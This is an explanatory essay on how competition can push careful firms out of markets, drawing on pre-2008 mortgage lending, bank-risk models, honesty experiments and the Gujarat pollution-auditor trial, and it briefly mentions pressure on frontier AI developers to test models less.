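# How competition pushed careful firms out of markets, what regulation did about it, and what carries over to frontier AI

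## What it means for competition to push careful firms out

In most trades, competition rewards firms that serve their customers better or more cheaply. Some economists, regulators and criminologists argue that in certain markets it also rewards carelessness. A firm that checks less can charge less and turn away fewer customers, so it takes business from more careful rivals until its unchecked work leads to losses, which can take years. US mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis is the usual example. The same concern now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their day, because a company that spends less time testing a model can release it sooner.

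Before the crisis, borrowers with no proof of income could still get a mortgage through a stated-income loan, in which the lender did not check the income the borrower claimed. Wells Fargo, a large San Francisco bank, made few such loans to people with low credit scores and refused to offer mortgages whose monthly payments did not cover the interest, so that the debt grew. Other lenders took that business. In its annual report for 2007, Wells Fargo (2008) estimated that it had given up between two and four percent of the mortgage market from 2004 to 2006 by being cautious, which in 2006 alone meant $60 billion to $120 billion of lending. By 2008 some of those rivals had failed, and Wells Fargo was again the country's largest mortgage lender, with 16% of new loans, according to *Riders on the storm*, a Fortune profile of the bank (Lashinsky, 2009).

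However, the Justice Department's announcement of a 2018 settlement, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $2.09 Billion Penalty*, alleges that in 2005 the same bank set out to double its output of riskier loans and loosened its rules for stated-income lending to do it. When the bank compared a sample of these loans with tax returns, the stated income differed from the reported income by more than 20% in over 70% of them. The government alleged that the bank then kept many such loans out of its own holdings and sold at least 73,539 of them to investors. Nearly half of those defaulted. Fortune (2018) also reported an allegation that a campaign named "Courageous Underwriting" pushed staff to approve riskier loans. Wells Fargo admitted no liability. The allegations do not flatly contradict the annual report, where the bank disclaimed stated-income loans only "below certain credit scores". But if the allegations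 are right, the best-known careful lender of the period was copying its rivals while losing business to them.

### Four ways prudence can disappear

Prudence here means accepting a disadvantage now, such as charging a higher price, refusing a customer or taking longer over checks, to lower the chance of a large later loss. In mortgage lending, it mostly means lending standards, the tests a borrower must pass. The chapter *Bad Lenders Drive Out the Good* in *Financial Shock*, a book on the crisis, describes the older practice of requiring careful appraisals, sizable down payments, and proof of a stable job and a reliable income. "Competitive selection for risk" means that careful firms lose market share, copy their rivals or leave because carelessness is cheaper until losses arrive, so the market becomes riskier without anyone having to decide that it should.

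In the simplest case, careful firms lose market share to less careful ones. If a lax lender grows and a strict one shrinks, the average loan gets worse even though neither has changed its rules.

Copying is harder to spot because the careful firm survives. Bitner (2010), a former lender who testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, described what happened to Residential Funding, a company that bought subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit). It was known as the conservative firm in the trade. When Wall Street banks moved in, it fell from the top five buyers to barely the top 20 within a few years. In 2003 it began to accept loans with no down payment to borrowers with a credit score of 560, when the trade generally regarded 580 as the floor. The loans did so badly that the company withdrew the offer almost at once.

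Some firms leave the market. Bitner's company had more than 100 competitors, and its income per loan fell sharply from 2003 as the biggest lenders cut prices. By late 2004, Bitner and many colleagues thought the risks outweighed the rewards. Bitner's ownership ended in 2005, and HousingWire, the trade publication where Bitner later worked, described the firm as defunct. But this is weak evidence that prudence drove it out. Bitner also testified that nearly 40% of the company's business in its first four months came from a type of loan that Bitner considered absurd. The company was a middleman with thin margins, and larger lenders that packaged loans themselves could undercut it whether it was careful or not.

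Finally, a firm can overrule or replace its cautious people while keeping its name, written rules and market share, so the change would not appear in market-share figures. A former underwriter at the lender IndyMac, whose job was to decide whether loan applications passed, said that upper management would push through loans she had rejected (Hudson 2008, *IndyMac*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending). The same can happen to outside checkers. Starting in December 2000, 11,000 property appraisers signed a petition complaining that lenders withheld work from appraisers who refused to inflate values and blacklisted honest ones, according to *Testimony of Dennis J. Black* (2010), given to the crisis commission. Brokers did not need to apply pressure, according to Bitner, because they tried different appraisers until one reliably produced the number they wanted.

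A related idea is Gresham's dynamic, named after the old law that bad money drives out good. In *How Trust is Abused in Free Markets*, the criminologist William Black applies it to cheating that gives a firm an advantage and so drives honest rivals out. In his example, dumping toxic waste in a river costs less than disposing of it properly, so where enforcement is lax, a company that hires a dumper has lower costs than one that obeys the law. Competitive selection for risk differs in that it can happen without cheating. Bitner's first loan under the absurd programme went to foreclosure within a year, and by Bitner's account it involved no fraud, only a bad estimate of risk.

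### The conditions the claim needs

A careless firm can win and keep customers only in a market where care costs money now, the losses from carelessness come late or rarely, customers cannot see the difference or do not mind it, and someone other than the firm bears part of the loss.

Mortgage lenders could check a borrower's income for little money, but they lost many sales by doing so. Bitner put the extra interest on a stated-income loan at three-eighths of a percentage point, or about $1,500 a year on a $400,000 loan. Borrowers who paid it skipped the paperwork, and their brokers avoided the risk that a pay stub would end the deal. A broker might earn $10,000 on a subprime loan of that size, and nothing if it fell through.

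Rising house prices hid bad loans for years, because borrowers who could not pay could sell or refinance. In a 2008 Federal Register notice explaining a new lending rule, the Federal Reserve reported that loans with little or no documentation rose from 20% of securitised subprime lending in 2000 to 30% in 2004 and 40% in 2006. Serious delinquency on adjustable-rate subprime loans reached almost 28% in May 2008, five times its level in mid-2005. A lender that stayed strict from 2000 would have waited most of a decade for evidence that it was right.

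The argument that competition pushes careful firms out fails if buyers can see care and value it, because a careful firm can then charge for it. Whether buyers see and value care is a more complicated question for mortgages, because lenders have two sets of customers, borrowers and the investors who buy the loans. Borrowers rarely know how strictly a lender checks applications, and the Federal Register notice adds that they may take an approval as a sign that they can afford the loan. Many also welcome easy approval. Investors do want care, but one bundle could contain loans from tens of lenders and thousands of brokers, and investors often relied on credit ratings instead of checking the loans themselves.

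### Who bears the loss

The last condition is loss shifting, in which owners keep the gains from a risk while creditors, insurers, taxpayers or bystanders bear part of the loss. Dennis Black recalled that some property developers in the 1980s bought small savings banks and in effect lent the depositors' money to themselves. Federal insurance covered the deposits, so taxpayers could have to cover losses if the projects failed.

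How much loss an owner can shift to others depends on capital, the owners' own money in the business. At the end of 2007, Wells Fargo reported $7 of capital and reserves against bad loans for every $100 of assets, compared with $5 at its large rivals. If $100 of assets lost $8, other people would bear $1 of the loss at Wells Fargo and $3 at the typical rival. A capital requirement makes owners fund a minimum share of a bank's assets with their own money, so that they absorb losses first. The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* points out that it also limits how much a bank can lend, because each loan the bank keeps ties up some capital.

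Securitisation loosens that limit. A lender, or an investment bank that buys from it, bundles thousands of loans and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The original lender gets its money back, lends again, and no longer holds the risk. Contracts often required lenders to buy back loans that broke the terms of sale, but the Federal Reserve noted in the same rule that this promise is worth little from a company with few assets. One proposed remedy is risk retention, which requires whoever sells loans to investors to keep part of the risk.

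Securitisation also lets buyers set the standard for everyone who sells to them. In Duke University's *Interview with Kevin Peranio* (2021), Peranio, who worked for the lender First Magnus during the boom, says that independent lenders would always take more risk than banks but "could never risk what they could not sell". As he remembers it, most banks at the time would not lend to anyone with a credit score below 660. Independent lenders made those loans, and banks then bought them as investments. Regulators call it leakage when a risky activity shifts from firms that a rule covers to firms outside it. Here, the banks' own caution, rather than a rule, shifted the lending to independent firms.

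Franchise value and gatekeepers both counteract the pressure to be less careful. Franchise value (also called charter value) is the future profit a firm forfeits if it fails. A bank that expects to earn well for twenty years has a lot to lose from one bad gamble. Gatekeepers are auditors, credit raters, appraisers and inspectors whose approval others rely on. They can stop a race to lower standards, but the firms they check often pay them, and competing for those clients can lead gatekeepers to lower their own standards.

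Unlike most gatekeepers, mortgage insurers lost money when a borrower defaulted. Until about 2000, Bitner testified, a lender that wanted to securitise a loan for more than 80% of a home's value had to insure it, and the insurers tended to be cautious. Then the rating agency Standard & Poor's concluded that borrowers who took a second loan in place of a down payment were no more likely to default than those with one large loan. Other agencies agreed, so lenders could use a second loan and skip the insurer. That left the checking to rating agencies, which had none of their own money at stake. Standard & Poor's reversed its view six years later.

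### Two views of what competition does

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier, and *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss, 2012) sets out both views. On the "competition-fragility" view, more competition cuts profit margins, which reduces a bank's franchise value, and a bank with less to lose takes more risk. On the "competition-stability" view, market power is the danger because a bank with few rivals charges higher interest, which makes loans harder to repay.

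Outside banking, the case for competition rests largely on reputation. William Black's essay replies to the economist Daniel Klein, who argued that honest firms find ways to prove their honesty. In Klein's example, a motorist whose car breaks down far from home has reason to distrust the local garage and more reason to trust a national repair chain such as Meineke, which would damage its whole brand by cheating one stranger. Klein concluded that markets deal with the problem without regulation. Black answered that cheats imitate whatever signal honest firms adopt, and that a jury had just found that Meineke defrauded its franchisees by diverting their advertising fees. An appeals court reversed the judgment, though Black maintains that the deception was clear. The example supports Klein's argument about as much as it weakens it. By Black's own account, Meineke had good reason not to cheat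 motorists, who could take their business elsewhere, and it exploited its franchisees, who would find it hardest to notice.

People who trust competition usually blame the crises on guarantees, fraud or bad policy. Peranio traces the worst of 2008 to the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law meant to widen access to credit. The law's age means that by itself it poorly explains why lending standards fell between 2000 and 2006, although later housing policy could still be at fault. The crisis commission split over the causes, and its majority and minority reached separate findings, which Wallison (2011) discussed in testimony to Congress, *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. The leaders of Wells Fargo made a stronger case for competition. Careless lenders were going under, and the bank's annual report called this "swift retribution" one of capitalism's strengths. But before the end of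 the year the US Treasury had put $25 billion into Wells Fargo, over its chairman's protests, and money into eight other banks, so careless lenders were not the only ones affected.

The two camps partly agree. A government guarantee is a form of loss shifting, and people who think competition breeds risk also use loss shifting to explain why owners gamble. The camps disagree about whether extra competitors add to the risk once guarantees are in place, and whether removing guarantees and punishing fraud would be enough. The answer may also vary by country. *Does FinTech Increase Bank Risk Taking?* (2024), an International Monetary Fund paper on more than 10,000 financial institutions, found more risk-taking where new technology-based lenders had a larger presence, with tentative signs of the opposite in some places with stronger institutions. The association may not be causal, because new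 lenders may prefer countries where banks were already taking risks.

### What would count as evidence

If competition pushes careful firms out, they should lose market share before risky business produces losses, and lose it to firms that check less. Wells Fargo's loss of share fits this pattern, but the estimate is the bank's own, from a letter to shareholders written after the market had turned. Not all the lost business was risky, either. Lashinsky (2007), in *Wells Fargo*, recalls seeking an ordinary mortgage with a rate fixed for five years as a loyal customer in 2004. The bank's offer was not remotely competitive, and JPMorgan Chase got the loan. Wells Fargo may have lost some of its share because its loans were expensive rather than because it was careful.

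A general fall in lending standards would not be enough to show that competition pushed careful lenders out. If every lender had relaxed its standards because house prices were rising and defaults looked unlikely, the stricter lenders need not have lost market share, and standards should have loosened no more in towns with many competing lenders than in towns with few. The two explanations are hard to separate because looser lending was partly why prices rose. The Federal Reserve observed that it let people borrow more and bid up houses, so a study that treats prices as an outside cause may attribute some of competition's effect to prices. The later collapse of careless lenders does little to show which explanation is right, since they would have collapsed whatever had made them careless.

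Each kind of evidence has limits. A formal model can show that the argument is logically consistent and which condition it depends on, but not that any real market meets that condition. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single cause by assigning people to conditions at random, but the stakes are small and the experiments last hours instead of years. A natural experiment, in which a rule or accident of history exposes otherwise similar firms to different conditions, is closer to real business, but its result may hold only for that time and place. Loan and accident records can date a decline across a whole market, but many things change at once, which makes the cause hard to identify. Investigators in official inquiries can read internal emails and question managers under oath, which provides the best evidence of motive, but they mostly examine firms that failed and seldom those that felt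 the same pressure and resisted it.

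## Economic models of when competition rewards risk

Suppose a lender lends 100 for a year, using money that costs it 4. In nine years out of ten, every borrower repays. In the tenth, borrowers fail to repay 20 of the 100. If the lender charges 6% interest, it makes 2 in a good year and loses 18 in a bad one (6 of interest, minus 4 for funding, minus 20 of bad loans). Its average profit is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, so a lender that bears all its losses has to charge at least 6% to break even.

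A rival offers the same borrowers 5%. It makes 1 in a good year and loses 19 in a bad one. If its owners had to cover the whole loss, they would lose 1 a year on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1). But suppose they have put in only 5 of their own money and can walk away once it is gone. They then make an average profit of 0.4 a year (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4), even though the business as a whole still loses 1 a year on average. The other 14 of the bad-year loss falls on depositors, or on the government if it insures them, at an average cost of 1.4 a year.

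Borrowers choose the rival because it charges 5% instead of 6%. The chance of six years without a bad one is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, and the chance of ten such years is 35%. The careful lender will more likely than not spend six years losing customers to a competitor that has never reported a loss.

The rival's advantage depends on how much its owners can lose. On average, lending at 5% brings them 0.9 from good years and costs them a tenth of their stake in bad years, so they gain only if they have less than 9 at stake. With more, they would do better to leave the business to the careful lender. With the invented numbers used here, even the owners of Wells Fargo, which had more capital than its large rivals, would have gained by lending at 5%, because they had only about 7 at stake.

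So far prudence has meant charging enough, but the same arithmetic applies to checking loans. Suppose that checks costing 1 per 100 lent would prevent all the bad loans, which cost 2 a year on average. A lender that checks breaks even at 5%. A lender that does not check breaks even at 4% plus a ninth of what its owners stand to lose, which comes to 6% if they bear the full loss of 18, but only about 4.6% if they can lose only 5. In the second case, the lender that checks loses business to the one that does not, even though its checks save twice what they cost.

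This assumes that whoever bears the other 14 does not charge for it. If depositors saw the risk and demanded an extra 1.4 a year on average, the rival's owners would again lose 1. Insured depositors have no reason to demand more, and an insurer that charges every bank the same premium does not charge the rival for its extra risk.

### What owners lose when a bank fails

The owners in this example lose only the money they put in. The owners of a profitable bank would also lose its franchise value.

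Let m be the profit from a year of safe lending and V the value today of the profits from all later years. A gamble adds g to this year's profit if it succeeds, but with probability p it fails and the bank closes. Safe lending is worth m + V to the owners. The gamble is worth (1 − p)(m + g + V), because they get nothing if it fails. The gamble is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p)g > p(m + V).

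The left side is the average extra gain, and the right side is the average cost of forfeiting this year's safe profit and the bank's future profits.

If a gamble adds 2 and fails one time in ten, the left side is 1.8, so the gamble is worth taking when m + V is below 18. A bank that earns 1 every year, and values each year's profit 5% less than the previous year's, has an m + V of 20 and lends safely. If competition cuts its yearly profit to 0.8, m + V falls to 16 and the bank takes the same gamble, even though its owners' taste for risk hasn't changed.

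Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, applied this reasoning to US deposit insurance. For about fifty years, banks had paid a fixed premium regardless of their risk. That should have encouraged risk-taking from the start, but serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that competition had reduced the value of a bank charter, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital.

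Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, built a fuller model in which banks compete for deposits by offering interest, then choose between a prudent investment and a gamble that earns less on average but more if it succeeds. As competition for deposits intensifies, the interest banks pay approaches what the prudent investment earns, and their future profits shrink towards zero. Once competition is intense enough, the only equilibrium in which all banks behave alike has them all gambling and holding no capital.

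The usual remedy is a capital requirement, which gives owners more to lose. But Hellmann and colleagues point out that capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so a requirement also lowers its profits in every future year. In the example above, 1 more of capital adds 1 to what the owners lose if the bank fails. If that capital costs 0.06 a year more than deposits, however, m + V falls by 1.2, which outweighs the added 1 and gives the bank slightly more reason to gamble. The more a bank values future profits, the more m + V falls.

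Enough capital would still stop the gambling, but the amount needed in the model is inefficiently large because banks can bid for each other's deposits. If a bank has just enough capital to make gambling and safe lending equally attractive, gambling must earn more this year on each deposit to make up for the risk to the bank's future. The bank can therefore offer savers slightly more interest, draw deposits from its rivals and gamble with them. A ceiling on deposit rates prevents this and also protects franchise value. Hellmann and colleagues prove that regulators can always combine a ceiling with a lower capital requirement so that depositors are paid the same as under capital rules alone and banks are better off. Limiting the number of banks also raises franchise value, but it leaves each bank free to bid for deposits.

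Interest-rate ceilings also have drawbacks. In the 1960s and 1970s, American banks that could not offer higher interest competed with free toasters, new branches and advertising, which used up some of the profit that the ceiling was supposed to protect. The history is also less clear than the model. The United States abolished its ceilings before the savings and loan crisis, whose losses Hellmann and colleagues put at $180 billion, and East Asian countries liberalised banking before the crises of 1997. But in East Asia, liberalisation brought new competitors and new kinds of risky business at the same time, while governments did little to strengthen supervision, so the crises there do not show how much of the damage competition caused.

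In a preliminary paper, *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, Corbae and Levine (2019) favour making banks safer without restricting competition. In their model, competition makes banks more fragile, but better governance and tighter limits on borrowing can prevent that.

### When buyers cannot recognise care

Careful sellers can also disappear when there is no guarantee and no limit on owners' losses. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can happen in the used-car market. Sellers know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold.

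But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is now worth about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every lower price, so no car sells.

Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law but thought the analogy incomplete, because both sides of a trade can presumably tell good money from bad, while a car buyer cannot tell a good car from a lemon. He also concluded that the cost of fraud includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

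Investors who bought bundles of mortgages were in a similar position to the car buyers. If they could not tell carefully checked loans from the rest, they would pay the same for both, and a lender that spent money on checks would not get it back. But the lemons model also predicts that such a market shrinks, because buyers know the average quality and pay accordingly. In the mortgage boom, lending with little or no documentation grew for years. So the model can explain why investors paid no premium for care, but not why they bought so many bad loans. They must have misjudged the average quality or trusted a rating or guarantee.

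Akerlof expected private institutions to solve some of these problems. A merchant who can judge and guarantee quality can profit from doing so. This seems not to have been enough in the used-car trade. Black writes that the great majority of dealers used to wind back odometers, and that the practice became rare through regulation, enforcement and voluntary efforts by the most reputable dealers.

### Owners who plan to go bankrupt

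*Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes owners who, unlike those in the franchise-value model, do not care whether their gamble succeeds. Suppose a savings bank is worth 10, but lax accounting rules let its owner take out 12. The owner has the bank borrow enough to pay out the 12, then lets it default. Any deal that adds 1 to this year's payout is then attractive, even if it costs the bank 50 later, because someone else bears the later loss. The total damage can therefore be much larger than what the owner takes. If the rules allow a payout of only 9, the owner does better by running the bank properly.

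Looting requires a lender that keeps lending on bad terms. Private lenders would protect themselves or stop lending, so Akerlof and Romer expect looting mainly where a government guarantees a firm's debts. Their main example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, small banks that took insured deposits and lent them mostly for property. Many did not verify what applicants told them, and some did not have borrowers fill in an application. Akerlof and Romer argue that gambling cannot explain this behaviour, because a lender who gambles on loans still wants them to be repaid.

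In one of their cases, Southmark traded a group of businesses to a savings association it owned, in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the businesses at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the swap. Two years later, it was clear that the businesses had negative value.

Looting does not require competition, since a monopolist could do it too, but it can hurt careful competitors. In Dallas, property prices and construction kept rising after vacancies had soared. Akerlof and Romer model a land market in which honest investors treat rising prices as a sign of real demand, and find that even a fairly small number of looters can move prices a lot. An honest lender in such a market either trusts the inflated prices or loses borrowers to lenders that do.

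Looting also weakens the case for relying on capital requirements. Requiring more capital should deter owners from gambling, but it does much less to prevent looting by an owner who can overstate that capital in the same accounts that hide the looting.

### Why lenders stop checking in a boom

Lending standards can also fall without fraud or a guarantee. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Lending Booms and Lending Standards*, explain this by what banks know about one another's customers. Some applicants to a bank are new to borrowing, and no bank knows much about them. Others apply because their own bank, which knows them well, turned them down.

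Suppose 30 such rejects, all bad risks, apply along with 40 newcomers, a tenth of whom are bad risks. Nearly half of the applicants are then bad risks (34 of 70), so it makes sense for the bank to demand collateral, which people who expect to default are reluctant to pledge. If a boom instead brings 400 newcomers of the same quality, only about one applicant in six is a bad risk (70 of 430). The bank can then make money by lending to everyone who asks, and a competitor that still demands collateral loses its good applicants, who would rather not pledge any.

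In the model, this leads to more lending, worse loans, lower bank profits and a greater risk of a crisis. But Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also find that the total gains from lending are larger when standards are lower, so looser standards are not simply a mistake, at least until a crisis comes.

Fishman, Parker and Straub (2020), in *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards*, model how one bank's strict checks can harm other banks. When a bank rejects bad borrowers, they stay in the pool of applicants that every bank draws from later. The worse pool gives other banks more reason to screen, so strict lending can outlast the downturn that started it. If the model is right, some of the loosening after a downturn corrects excessive caution.

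### The case that competition makes banks safer

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and De Nicolò argued that the franchise-value models covered how banks compete for deposits but neglected how they compete for borrowers. In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003), they complained that this literature had led regulators to encourage anti-competitive mergers to reduce instability.

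Their argument starts with a borrower who chooses how much risk to take. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. One returns 120 for certain. The other returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it returns nothing, the business defaults and its owner doesn't have to cover the debt. At 8% interest, the safe project leaves the owner 12 and the risky one leaves 11 on average (half of 22), so the owner chooses the safe project. At 12% interest, the safe project leaves 8 and the risky one leaves 9 on average, so the owner chooses the risky project.

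The franchise-value argument also applies to borrowers, who take more risk when they have little profit to protect. Competition between banks reduces the bank's profit on a loan but increases the borrower's. A bank with few rivals charges more, which makes the debt harder to repay and pushes borrowers towards riskier projects. In this example, a bank that understood its borrowers would raise its rate no higher than 10%, just before they switched to the riskier project. In Boyd and De Nicolò's model, however, borrowers' risk rises gradually with the interest rate, so a bank with market power accepts some extra defaults in return for higher interest.

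*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) extended the model to banks that can also buy safe government bonds. It also reported that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, both in the United States and in a sample of 134 other countries. In the extended model, further competition still lowers the risk of failure once there are enough banks in the market. But although the model was built to defend competition, it also allows banks to be safest when they have the fewest rivals. If there are very few banks, they may all hold only bonds and make no loans, in which case they cannot fail but are of no use to borrowers.

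*Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* responds to Boyd and De Nicolò with a model in which banks can change whom they lend to. When competition makes existing borrowers safer, banks switch to riskier ones to make up the difference. Because competition also reduces their franchise value, they end up taking more risk than before, which reverses Boyd and De Nicolò's result.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, dropped Boyd and De Nicolò's assumption that a bank's loans all succeed or all fail together. If every loan fails, the interest rate doesn't affect whether the bank survives, because no borrower pays it. In practice, some borrowers default while others keep paying, and the interest from those who pay helps cover the losses. Lower rates therefore reduce defaults, but they also reduce the income that covers losses from the remaining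 ones.

The result can change direction as competition increases. The figures below are invented and are per 100 lent by a bank whose owners have put in 5.

| Market | Interest income above the cost of funds | Income plus owners' money | Losses in a bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 10 | 15 | 16 | Fails |
| Some rivals | 6 | 11 | 10 | Survives |
| Many rivals | 2 | 7 | 8 | Fails |

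Cutting loan rates makes borrowers much safer when rates are high. When rates are already low, borrowers have little room to become safer, and a further cut mainly reduces the interest income that the bank can use to cover loan losses. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the risk of failure generally falls at first as banks enter a market and then rises. That would help explain why studies of different markets reach different answers.

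### What data could decide it

The models differ mainly in who chooses the risk. In the work of Keeley and of Hellmann and colleagues, the bank chooses, and it takes more risk as its profits shrink. Boyd and De Nicolò instead model the borrower's choice, which becomes safer as loans get cheaper. Both effects can occur in the same market, and the outcome then depends on which is larger and on how many loans fail together.

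Boyd and De Nicolò's argument also depends on banks competing by cutting interest rates. In the mortgage boom, lenders often competed by checking borrowers less. Borrowers paid extra interest on stated-income loans, for which lenders didn't verify income, so this kind of competition raised their debt burden instead of lowering it. Where lenders compete mostly on ease of approval, models in which competition increases risk seem to fit the facts better.

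Researchers could separate these effects with records of individual loans, but not with counts of failed banks. If Boyd and De Nicolò are right, interest rates on loans should fall when a new bank arrives in a town, and borrowers with the same income and credit history should then default less often. If Hellmann and colleagues are right, the established banks should start lending to riskier people or hold less capital. The records would also need to include what each lender checked before making a loan, because loans can become easier to get without becoming cheaper.

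The new bank must also have arrived for reasons unrelated to local risk. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2020), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, meet this condition by using a nineteenth-century American rule that doubled the capital a new national bank needed in towns of more than 6,000 people. The country had no deposit insurance at the time.

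## Experiments on competition, honesty and who pays the inspector

Economic models mostly assume that people do whatever pays best. Experiments can test whether competition makes people less honest, but researchers can set up competition and measure honesty in dozens of ways, and earlier experiments had conflicting results.

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part online, about 400 for each design.

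In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they claimed. In the competitive version, they could also win 70 pence by claiming more than a rival. The gap between claimed and real scores measured dishonesty. In another design, the best of 25 people at positioning sliders on a screen won £10, and everyone then said how much of 50 pence they would give to charity.

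On average, competition worsened behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144), less than half the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than one from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

Results differed across the 45 designs by much more than chance would explain. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two gave such evidence that it made them behave better, and 36 gave neither. The spread in true effects between designs was about twice the average effect. By a rough calculation from those figures, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten. Individual designs found effects ranging from a moderate harm (0.48) to a smaller benefit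 (0.31), so a single experiment on competition and honesty is weak evidence, whatever its result.

Markets reward dishonesty when cheating helps a firm win, so the most relevant designs should be those in which a person's conduct affected their chance of winning, as it did in 26 of the 45. But that feature and two others together explained only about 6% of the variation, although Huber and colleagues had limited power to detect such differences. One team reexamined its own data and found that only the losers of its number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations (The Conversation, 2023). Nobody had yet replicated that finding.

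### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors often have customers who want them to cheat, unlike the players in these online games. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. The rules limited how long an auditor could keep the same client, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to conduct audits.

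*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and both factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300). An auditor who took every measurement would have lost money on a typical job, so many probably skipped some. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

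The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

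Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what the factories were emitting.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
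| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They even reported some very clean factories as just below the limit, perhaps because inventing an ordinary reading cost less than documenting a good one. The new system greatly reduced false reports but did not end them.

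Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Higher income does not explain it either, because these firms had the extra income whichever factory they were visiting. Duflo and colleagues also estimated that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average price. On average, an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them made slightly less money per job.

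Factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit.

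This pattern fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports gave factories a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The trial cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings. Re-checks would do less if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year later. When it did, the pollution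 that auditors reported at factories under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay made reports more honest, though something else may have changed at the same time.

The trial lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks could in time start colluding with auditors. Tentative estimates put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. The regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. India's national rules now assign registered auditors at random too, as Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and weak transparency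 could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

In laboratory markets, researchers can change one part of an audit system at a time, although the participants are students or other volunteers instead of working auditors. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors violated their independence significantly less often when investors, rather than managers, had that power. The total value produced in the market also rose when violations fell, so investors' gains did not come entirely from managers.

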